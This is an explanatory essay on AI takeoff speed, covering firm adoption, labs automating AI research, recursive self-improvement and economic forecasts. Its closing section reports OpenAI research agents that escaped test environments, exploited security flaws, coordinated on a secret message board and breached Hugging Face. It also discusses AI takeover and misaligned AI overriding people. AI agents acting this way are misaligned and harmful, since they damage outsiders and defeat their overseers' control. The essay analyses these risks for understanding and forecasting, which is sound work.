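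A remote employee of this kind has to cope with missing information, unfamiliar software and unclear instructions, which is much of what makes office jobs hard to automate. Firms with weaker AI still have to reorganise around it. If the reply is right, adoption becomes easy for them only once developers have built something close to 100%-AI, so the delay comes from developing the AI rather than from reorganising the firm.

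Even then, some of the delay stays in the firm. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies are holding off because they fear liability. A bank might have to pay if an agent bought something the customer didn't want, and "anyone who thinks they might be liable" further along stops the activity. Even if an AI behaves like an employee, that doesn't settle who pays for its mistakes. A longer record of reliable work would, but building that record takes time, and each new model starts with a short one.

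### New firms built around AI

If old firms can't change, new ones may replace them, since a start-up has no old systems to remove. This happened to some extent with electrification. Individual motors, which replaced central shafts and belts, spread first in industries that were building new plants anyway, such as vehicles and electrical machinery.

New firms shorten the delay, but they need time to take over a market. A start-up with 0.1% of sales that triples in size every year needs between five and six years to reach half the market, or nine years if it only doubles each year. A hundred start-ups could do it much faster if customers are willing to switch. Switching is easy when the product is software or translation, but harder when customers have signed long contracts, when a business depends on its reputation, or when the law requires a licence.

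Competition could also speed up adoption at established firms before start-ups hold much of the market. A wholesaler that loses customers to a rival offering instant quotes will hurry to catch up, and it already has the stock, lorries and customer base. So far there is little sign of faster adoption outside technology. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven technology giants, and he reports that companies outside the sector are pulling back.

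### A takeoff too short for reorganising

Davidson points out that a short takeoff leaves firms no time to reorganise around weaker AI, and it can also remove their reason to try. In the J-curve example, the firm broke even after 40 months, while the median takeoff in Davidson's simulations with a low training requirement lasts about 20. A manager who knew that AI able to do whole jobs would arrive in 20 months would have no reason to spend two years redesigning the firm around AI that can do a fifth of them.

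The firm would save the cost of a reorganisation it didn't need, but it would gain almost nothing from AI in the meantime. Partial automation would then barely affect the economy. Most of the effect would come after AI could work as a remote employee, so the transition would start more slowly and then be steeper. By contrast, a takeoff of ten or fifteen years would give firms time to profit from 20%-AI, so the economic effects would start earlier and build up more evenly.

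Managers don't know how long takeoff will last. The executives in the NBER survey, who expected a gain of 1.4% in three years, weren't planning for a takeoff at all. Some preparation is worth doing however fast takeoff is. If the wholesaler puts its discounts in one database and decides who is responsible for a bad quote, it can use this year's AI for part of the job and a later one for all of it. If a firm waits until AI can do everything, AI may clean up the database in a weekend, but the firm's owners, insurers and customers will still have to agree on who bears the losses.

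## Whether the same limits apply inside AI laboratories

An AI laboratory can start using its newest model without waiting for insurers or customers to agree. This supports a serious objection to the idea that AI will spread slowly. If laboratories use AI to build better AI, they can go through several generations of models while other businesses are still adopting an earlier one. Capabilities takeoff would then be fast, and impact takeoff would lag behind it for as long as hospitals, builders and banks needed to adapt.

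Adoption seems to be much faster in AI laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a few percent of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that the vast majority of people he meets at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the contrast with other firms is large. In spring 2026, only about a fifth of American firms had used AI for anything in the previous two weeks.

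Most of the obstacles that slow the wholesaler are weaker in an AI laboratory. The staff can program, so they can fix a tool that doesn't work. Their code and experimental records are already on computers, where an AI can read them. Many tests, such as checking whether a change makes a program run faster, take minutes or hours. No law requires a licensed engineer to sign off on an experiment. A laboratory that gets ahead also attracts customers and investors, so its managers have a strong reason to move quickly.

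### What laboratories still need people for

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But people chose the goal and how to score the results, and Anthropic says Claude is still well behind people at choosing goals.

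Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's step with the researcher's. It preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The rise is informative, but Anthropic had picked moments when people made mistakes, so a score above 50% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

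Researchers outside the laboratories have reported less impressive results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in both cases, but the papers' authors rejected the resulting research. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the papers' authors may have been harsh judges of a rival answer to their own question.

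People also have to check the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is now the bottleneck in coding at Anthropic, and the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service.

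The company already leaves most supervision of its agents to software. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. Software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people received about 50 of them. Human review therefore slows a laboratory only to the extent that its managers require it, and competition gives them a reason to require less.

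Good results on small models may not hold at full scale. In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, but their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Testing ideas at full scale takes experimental compute, which could limit research however many ideas AI produces.

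Coordination gets harder as laboratories grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, at least half to two-thirds of employees have been there less than a year. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues that a popular product also requires marketing, legal and support staff, and that organisations built around products tend to get worse at research. He considers this the least important of the frictions he describes, and AI could reduce it by doing work that would otherwise need new staff.

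### When the feedback sustains itself

AI that helps build its successors creates a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask when the acceleration from such a loop would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. Automating all research wouldn't guarantee this, because progress could still slow down as good ideas got harder to find.

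Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, and AI capabilities, C. Better algorithms affect how hard it is to find the next improvement. They also raise C, and more capable AI helps with the search. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, here meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Growth speeds up by itself if

(elasticity of new improvements to A) + (elasticity of new improvements to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

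The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage, so once algorithms are twice as good, researchers have to add twice as much each year to keep the same growth rate. In industries from farming to chip-making, the first term is well below one, so firms have needed more and more researchers to keep growth steady. In AI, the second term has to make up the difference.

Shortages of people or data can weaken the second term. If AI can do only some steps of the research, the other steps have to wait for people, and each further improvement in the AI helps less. If a skill requires data that nobody has, better algorithms do little to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues note that some researchers think most apparent progress in algorithms really came from better data, while others think better algorithms mainly let a model learn more from the same data. If the second group is right,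 data is less likely to run short.

Because the elasticities can change, progress may speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needs any compute, the run still needs half as much as before, and progress then stops until AI can help with the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

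#### Putting numbers on the loop

To estimate the strength of the loop, they rearrange the condition into three quantities that laboratories could in principle measure:

return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

Capability points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they assume both triple every year. They estimate the third factor at about 6.5, based on how models' scores rise with training compute. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

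One estimate is that each one-point rise in Claude's score has increased research staff's output by only about 9%. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI, and Claude's score had risen by 16 points since then. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of about four.

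If algorithms get 10% better, the next model scores about 0.6 points higher. Researchers then need 10% more effort to keep the same pace, and the better model supplies between 5% and 6%. The rest has to come from more people or more chips.

So the loop seems to be a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself, but the estimate is very rough. The fourfold gain is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the latest points are worth more than the earlier ones. The result also depends on the return to research. The paper's highest estimate of algorithmic progress is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining.

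The paper also describes an experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and employs Cunningham. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1% of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. This suggests that agents quickly use up the easy ideas, at least on this task.

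The loop also needs only narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a clear score. If broader skills lag for lack of data, as Reed expects, AI research could speed up greatly without bringing 100%-AI much closer. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress might still lead to broader skills, for instance if an AI system discovered an algorithm that learns new jobs from very few examples.

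### How much faster development has become

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". METR worked with Anthropic's data but reached its own conclusions.

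| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Research tasks that take a skilled person a few days | OpenAI's system can do well-defined ones under human direction | Self-reported by OpenAI |
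| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve | About twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The amount of code is a poor measure of the pace of research. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time, and each advance needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the number of advances. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies for the pace of research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

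Anthropic's index rates AI's role in the company's AI R&D work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4, or "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other work records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that laboratories have no standard method for measuring AI's role and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

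The share of the work also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time.

OpenAI's intern still needs a lot of supervision. Help Net Security reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. People also still set OpenAI's research priorities, so its announcement is much more about carrying out research than choosing what to study.

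#### METR's estimate of a doubling

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

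METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement, saying the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

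Anthropic's earlier reports had found no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

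AI can double the pace of progress even if the feedback loop can't sustain itself. Suppose more staff and chips alone would bring one unit of progress a year, and AI's help turns each unit of progress into another half unit. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or 2. Progress is then twice as fast, but it would slow down if the laboratory stopped adding staff and chips. Davidson's simulations already include AI's help with research, so METR's result is no reason to halve his takeoff times.

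According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR looked for limits on Anthropic's progress and saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold the company back over the next 12 months. But METR's view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

Staff surveys deserve even less weight. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That would put the loop close to Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, which corresponds to a roughly tenfold speed-up over 16 capability points. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. METR (2026) had made similar complaints in May about a survey in an earlier Anthropic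 report, including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

### Whether slow customers slow the laboratories

Slow adoption could still hold back AI research by reducing its funding. If firms gain little from AI, they buy less of it, and investors become less willing to pay for chips, researchers and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a fuller version of their model, where more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the inputs needed to improve AI further. This economic feedback adds to the research loop, so together they could make AI progress self-sustaining even if the research loop alone is too weak.

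Leicht thinks laboratories can't avoid this dependence by keeping their best models to themselves. Companies and governments are betting on forecasts, and the sums may soon equal a sizeable part of some countries' GDP. To keep getting that money, he argues, developers will have to show what AI can do in the real economy.

A loss of investment would matter a lot over several years. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, crossing the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's best guess will take just under four years. If weak revenue cut the growth of training compute from about 3.6-fold a year to 1.8-fold, crossing them would take five and a half years, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

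So far, revenue shows no such weakness. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. Part of the increase comes from Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year and makes up a rising share of the total. Very few firms had integrated AI deeply by then, so laboratories evidently don't need the rest of the economy to reorganise before their revenue rises.

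Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, 77% more than the year before. That total is more than 14 times what the AI industry was earning in late 2025, though some of it is unrelated to AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. Investment on this scale depends on what people expect AI to earn, and those expectations could fall much faster than sales.

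This channel is also weaker in a short takeoff, because developers order chips and buildings one to three years ahead. A drop in revenue when 20%-AI arrives would reduce their computing capacity mostly after a 1.7-year takeoff had finished. In the meantime, slow adoption could even help research. Leicht observes that customers and researchers compete for the same chips, so a very successful product takes computing capacity away from the next model. If adoption is slow, a laboratory that still has money can give those chips to its researchers.

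### Whether research really comes first

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett question whether automation will matter first in AI research. They argue that formal research explains only a modest part of economic growth, while ordinary work makes up most of the economy, so AI would create far more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. They also think research takes much more than reasoning, because it requires running experiments, using equipment and working with other people. By the time AI could do all of that, it could do most other jobs too, and large parts of the economy would already be automated.

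If Erdil and Barnett are right, impact takeoff wouldn't lag far behind capabilities takeoff, and the income from broad automation would help pay for further progress. They later helped found Mechanize, which sells training tasks for automating ordinary work, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Their claim about research fits the evidence from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents could do the engineering but couldn't produce results that the authors accepted.

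But the value of a task doesn't determine when AI will take it over. Programming is a small part of the economy, yet laboratories automated much of it while most firms were still trying out chatbots. Laboratories also have a special reason to automate their own research, because a better model improves everything they sell. AI can speed up that research before it can do every part of a researcher's job. METR estimates that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace with models that still worked mainly as assistants.

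## Could capable AI arrive early and spread slowly?

If AI laboratories keep speeding up their own research while most other firms are still trying out chatbots, AI could become very capable years before it changes much else. In one such scenario, AI can readily do 80% of cognitive work by 2030, but people don't let it do half of that work until after 2040. Davidson guesses about three years for capabilities takeoff and ten for deployment, which would be a milder version of this scenario.

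Davidson's definition of "readily" means that firms could profitably switch this work to AI within a year, so the spread would take a decade only if many firms turned down that profit. They might do so because a law requires a human signature, insurers refuse to cover the AI, customers or staff object, or managers don't see the opportunity. Slow construction can also delay the effect on output, since builders still have to build the houses that AI designs.

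### How to recognise it

Four kinds of measurement would help to tell this scenario from its alternatives. The growth rates are only rough guides.

| Measure | Late arrival | Early arrival, slow spread | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: unfamiliar jobs that take a person weeks | AI fails at many of them | AI succeeds at most | AI succeeds at most |
| Depth of adoption: share of work that firms hand over completely | Stays low | Rises over a decade or more | Rises steeply within a few years |
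| Output growth in rich countries | About 2% a year | 3% to 10% a year | Above 10% and still rising |
| Physical investment | Spending on AI levels off or falls | Mostly data centres and their power supply | Spreads to robots, machine tools and factories |

Adoption and output could look the same in the first two columns for several years. Capability tests help tell them apart, but an AI can pass a test and still fail at a real job, so the best evidence comes from the firms that try hardest to use AI. If a new insurer with no old systems does the work of 500 people with 50, and established insurers don't copy it, the AI is ready but is spreading slowly. If even the new insurer needs 400 people, the AI isn't ready.

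Investment could give early warning of a fast takeoff, because companies order machines and power equipment long before these add to output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, suggests two other warning signs. It says people who expect AI to arrive late should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work that Claude leads is a slightly different measure, but it was rising fast.

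In late 2026 few firms had adopted AI deeply, investment was concentrated in data centres, and people still had to step in on many research tasks lasting a few hours. The American economy had grown by an average of 2.4% a year since 2021. These facts are compatible with all three columns, because a fast takeoff would also look ordinary just before it began.

### Tyler Cowen's half a percentage point

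The economist Tyler Cowen expects capable AI but slow growth. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He says his view of the technology is a weighted average of what he hears, often from people in the field.

Several of his reasons concern the parts of the economy that AI won't improve quickly. The Baumol effect shifts spending towards inefficient sectors, many of them government-run or subsidized. He cites faculty senate meetings as a reason to doubt that universities will adopt AI quickly. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, approval speed would limit how many reached patients. Energy shortages and workers who hate AI could create similar limits elsewhere.

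Cowen also uses the O-ring model, in which the weakest step determines how well the whole job goes. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. AI does nine steps, and a person does the tenth correctly 90% of the time. If AI gets each of its steps right 99% of the time, the job succeeds 82% of the time. Cutting AI's error rate to a tenth of that raises the success rate to only 89%, and perfect AI would raise it to 90%. He expects people to become the weak step wherever they work with AI, so most of a better model's extra intelligence would be wasted.

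This argument works only while the person stays in the job. As AI improves, a firm gains more by giving it the tenth step as well, unless the law or customers insist on a person. The O-ring model is therefore a good reason to expect small gains from AI that can do only nine steps, but it gives firms a reason to replace the person once AI can do all ten.

Cowen's other reasons come from history and financial markets. He cites the slow spread of electricity, though he expects AI to spread faster. American growth has stayed close to 2% a year through major changes in technology. He admits he can't fully explain this, and says others who can't explain it shouldn't confidently predict a very different rate. That is sensible advice, but the growth record comes from before any economy could manufacture its own workers.

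He also pointed out in February 2025 that market prices didn't imply a rapid transformation. Sarma and colleagues treat technology companies' huge investments as a forecast of one, though a weak forecast, since a company may invest mainly because it fears falling behind.

Half a percentage point a year for 30 years would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. That is a small effect for AI that could do most office work, even if it spreads slowly. The extra growth depends on both the total gain and the time it takes:

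| AI's total effect on output | Extra growth if spread over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.1% a year | 2.0% a year | 1.0% a year |
| 2 times | 7.2% a year | 3.5% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 4 times | 14.9% a year | 7.2% a year | 3.5% a year |

At Cowen's rate, AI would need about 140 years to double output. His forecast therefore requires a small total gain from AI as well as a decade or two of slow adoption. The gain could be small if the sectors that AI can't improve come to dominate spending. Someone who agrees with him about adoption but expects AI to eventually double output should forecast several times as much extra growth.

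### The faster scenario and the "diffusion crux"

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a much faster scenario. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public account of the view that larger models and AI-assisted research will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the late 2020s or early 2030s. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

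The scenario relies on recursive self-improvement, which slow adoption by customers wouldn't prevent. Sarma and colleagues cite projections that AI could carry out week-long parts of projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the fastest recent trend continued. That ability might be enough to start recursive self-improvement.

People who expect capable AI to affect the economy quickly think it could learn on the job, adapt to each firm and remove the obstacles to its own use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests that economic growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

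Sarma and colleagues call the dispute over how quickly AGI would transform the economy and society once it exists the "diffusion crux". They treat it separately from how quickly AI improves. They use the term "economic skeptics" for people who may expect AGI soon but don't expect economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

The evidence on how AI affects work is mixed. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on a task outside them. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of Danish workers found that AI had hardly affected the wider labour market by early 2024.

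All of this evidence comes from systems much weaker than AGI, so we can infer little from it about what AGI would do. Sarma and colleagues doubt that more data of this kind will settle the question, and think people may have to wait to see how well more capable AI copes with the barriers. The firms that try hardest to overcome those barriers could provide some of that evidence sooner.

### Forecasts that separate capability from growth

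In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked separately how good AI will be and how much that will matter, two guesses that most economic forecasts combine. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

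They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked which description a panel of experts would judge closest to the truth. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the five-day jobs. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. They explained that the scenarios described capabilities, and that rules, social norms or integration problems could delay the use of those capabilities.

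On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Respondents then forecast the average annual growth of American GDP over two five-year periods, both overall and for each scenario:

| Median forecast | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
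| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects economic growth fifteen years later to be only one percentage point higher than otherwise. In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

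The economists weren't very sure of their forecasts, though. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. Respondents disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. Economists who thought rapid progress was relatively likely didn't expect a larger boost to growth from it by 2030 than the others did.

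The survey didn't ask about growth between 2030 and 2044. Even if output quadrupled in those years, growing by nearly 10% a year, a forecast of 3.5% growth for the late 2040s could still come true. Few of the economists seem to have had such fast growth in mind. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that several of them doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth. The survey's early forecast period also leaves little time for AI to affect growth, since rapid progress by the end of 2030 might come after 2029. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so the sample may not be typical, although weighting the economists by experience and region changed the results little.

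In a larger survey in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116. The 69-year gap shows how much wording can change a forecast, since one question was about tasks and the other about whole occupations. It isn't evidence of slow diffusion. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. Language models drafted most of the RAND review, though people checked and revised it.

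### How a slow spread could suddenly speed up

While AI improves faster than firms adopt it, the amount of work it could do but doesn't keeps growing. On Davidson's figures, each percentage point of the world's cognitive work is worth about $500 billion a year. If AI's share rose from 10% to 40% in two years, it would take over work worth $15 trillion a year, or 15% of world output. If the same change took twenty years, people would have far more time to find other work.

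A laboratory could cause such a jump by keeping its best model for research and releasing it later. For this to change the economy quickly, the model must be much better than anything on sale, and firms must be able to use it without years of reorganisation. The laboratory also needs enough chips to serve its customers, though it could move some from research.

Competition makes laboratories less likely to withhold AI from sale for long. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that even a laboratory focused on research would probably sell some AI to earn money and attract investors, and that other companies might specialise in AI for the wider economy. A jump of this kind therefore requires a large lead, an agreement among laboratories, or a temporary government ban on sales by all of them.

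A barrier outside the laboratories could also fall. Video appointments with doctors spread within weeks in spring 2020, when Medicare relaxed its payment rules and patients had a strong reason to stay at home. Doctors and patients already had the cameras and internet connections they needed.

Removing one barrier helps much less when another is nearly as slow. Suppose a hospital must wait ten years for legal approval of an AI, eight for an insurer to cover it and three to retrain staff, with all three waits starting together. Abolishing the approval requirement saves only two years. The barriers also differ between sectors and countries, so most would fall at different times and cause a series of smaller jumps in adoption. A jump across the whole economy would need a change that affects many sectors at once, such as a national law on liability or a war that makes governments less cautious.

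More capable AI might also solve its own deployment problems, for instance by writing the safety case for a regulator or running the pilot project that convinces an insurer. This works if the obstacle is mainly a shortage of skilled labor and somebody gives the AI enough access to do the work. It works less well if people don't want AI in the role, or if an insurer wants to see five years of claims data.

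This route seems the most likely of the three to speed up office work broadly, because it doesn't depend on a single decision by a laboratory or government. Each firm's success also gives other firms a reason to try. But on any of the three routes, work that needs new machines would still have to wait for them to be built.

### Danger and power without economic growth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if the economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so a slow takeoff by this common definition would give people an obvious economic warning. The definition therefore encourages the view that people have plenty of time to deal with AI's risks while economic growth is slow.

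Kokotajlo thinks GDP is a poor measure of takeoff. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI can lead to both this point and faster economic growth, but each may require different abilities and take a different amount of time. Speeding up the world economy requires new products, factories and robots, and AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. Gaining political power might take only one very capable system. If that system cost $1 million a day to run, it would be too expensive for processing invoices, but a government or large company could still afford to run it.

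He gives several other ways danger could come first. Rival powers might keep their best AI for military use, so it adds little to GDP. Persuasive AI might damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on how to control AI. He would judge takeoff speed by other signs, such as whether smaller accidents give warning, whether many groups have powerful AI, and how widely people recognise the risk.

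Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output didn't clearly accelerate until much later. A critic replied that Europe was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population, for instance, grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times the earlier rate. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the leading countries is a better guide than world output, and that the example supports him less than he had thought. His main argument doesn't depend on the example, but that argument shows only that danger could come before growth.

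The most extreme version of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes him as expecting that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On this view, economic statistics would give no useful warning.

Slow adoption would also offer little protection from misaligned AI that could override human decisions, since it would not need permission to act. Davidson still thinks AI will probably have large economic effects before it can override people, because developers train it to do valuable work rather than to seize power, and because people will be trying to profit from AI and to prevent a takeover.

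The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a much smaller case of AI acting without permission. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. No customer had adopted this model and no regulator had approved it for any use, so it had no measurable role in the economy. It could still take part in the attack because that required only a laboratory's computers and a way out of the test.

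OpenAI's own staff didn't stop the models in time either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents coordinated the attack on a secret message board. The incident is strong evidence that AI can harm outsiders before anyone uses it commercially. It is only weak evidence about a takeover, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and the attack was far from a bid for lasting power.

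Slow adoption could even increase this kind of danger. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI may also be slow to use it to find flaws in its own network, while an attacker needs no approval to use it. Outsiders would also know less about the most capable systems if laboratories used them only internally. Sarma and colleagues report that some people find fast progress with slow diffusion especially worrying for this reason.

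Some forms of power depend on wide adoption. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions, countries gained power by spreading new technology through their whole economy, not necessarily by inventing it. If AI follows that pattern, slow diffusion will slow shifts in national power that depend on industry and wealth. It would do much less to delay a cyberattack or a faction using a few very capable systems to take control of a government.
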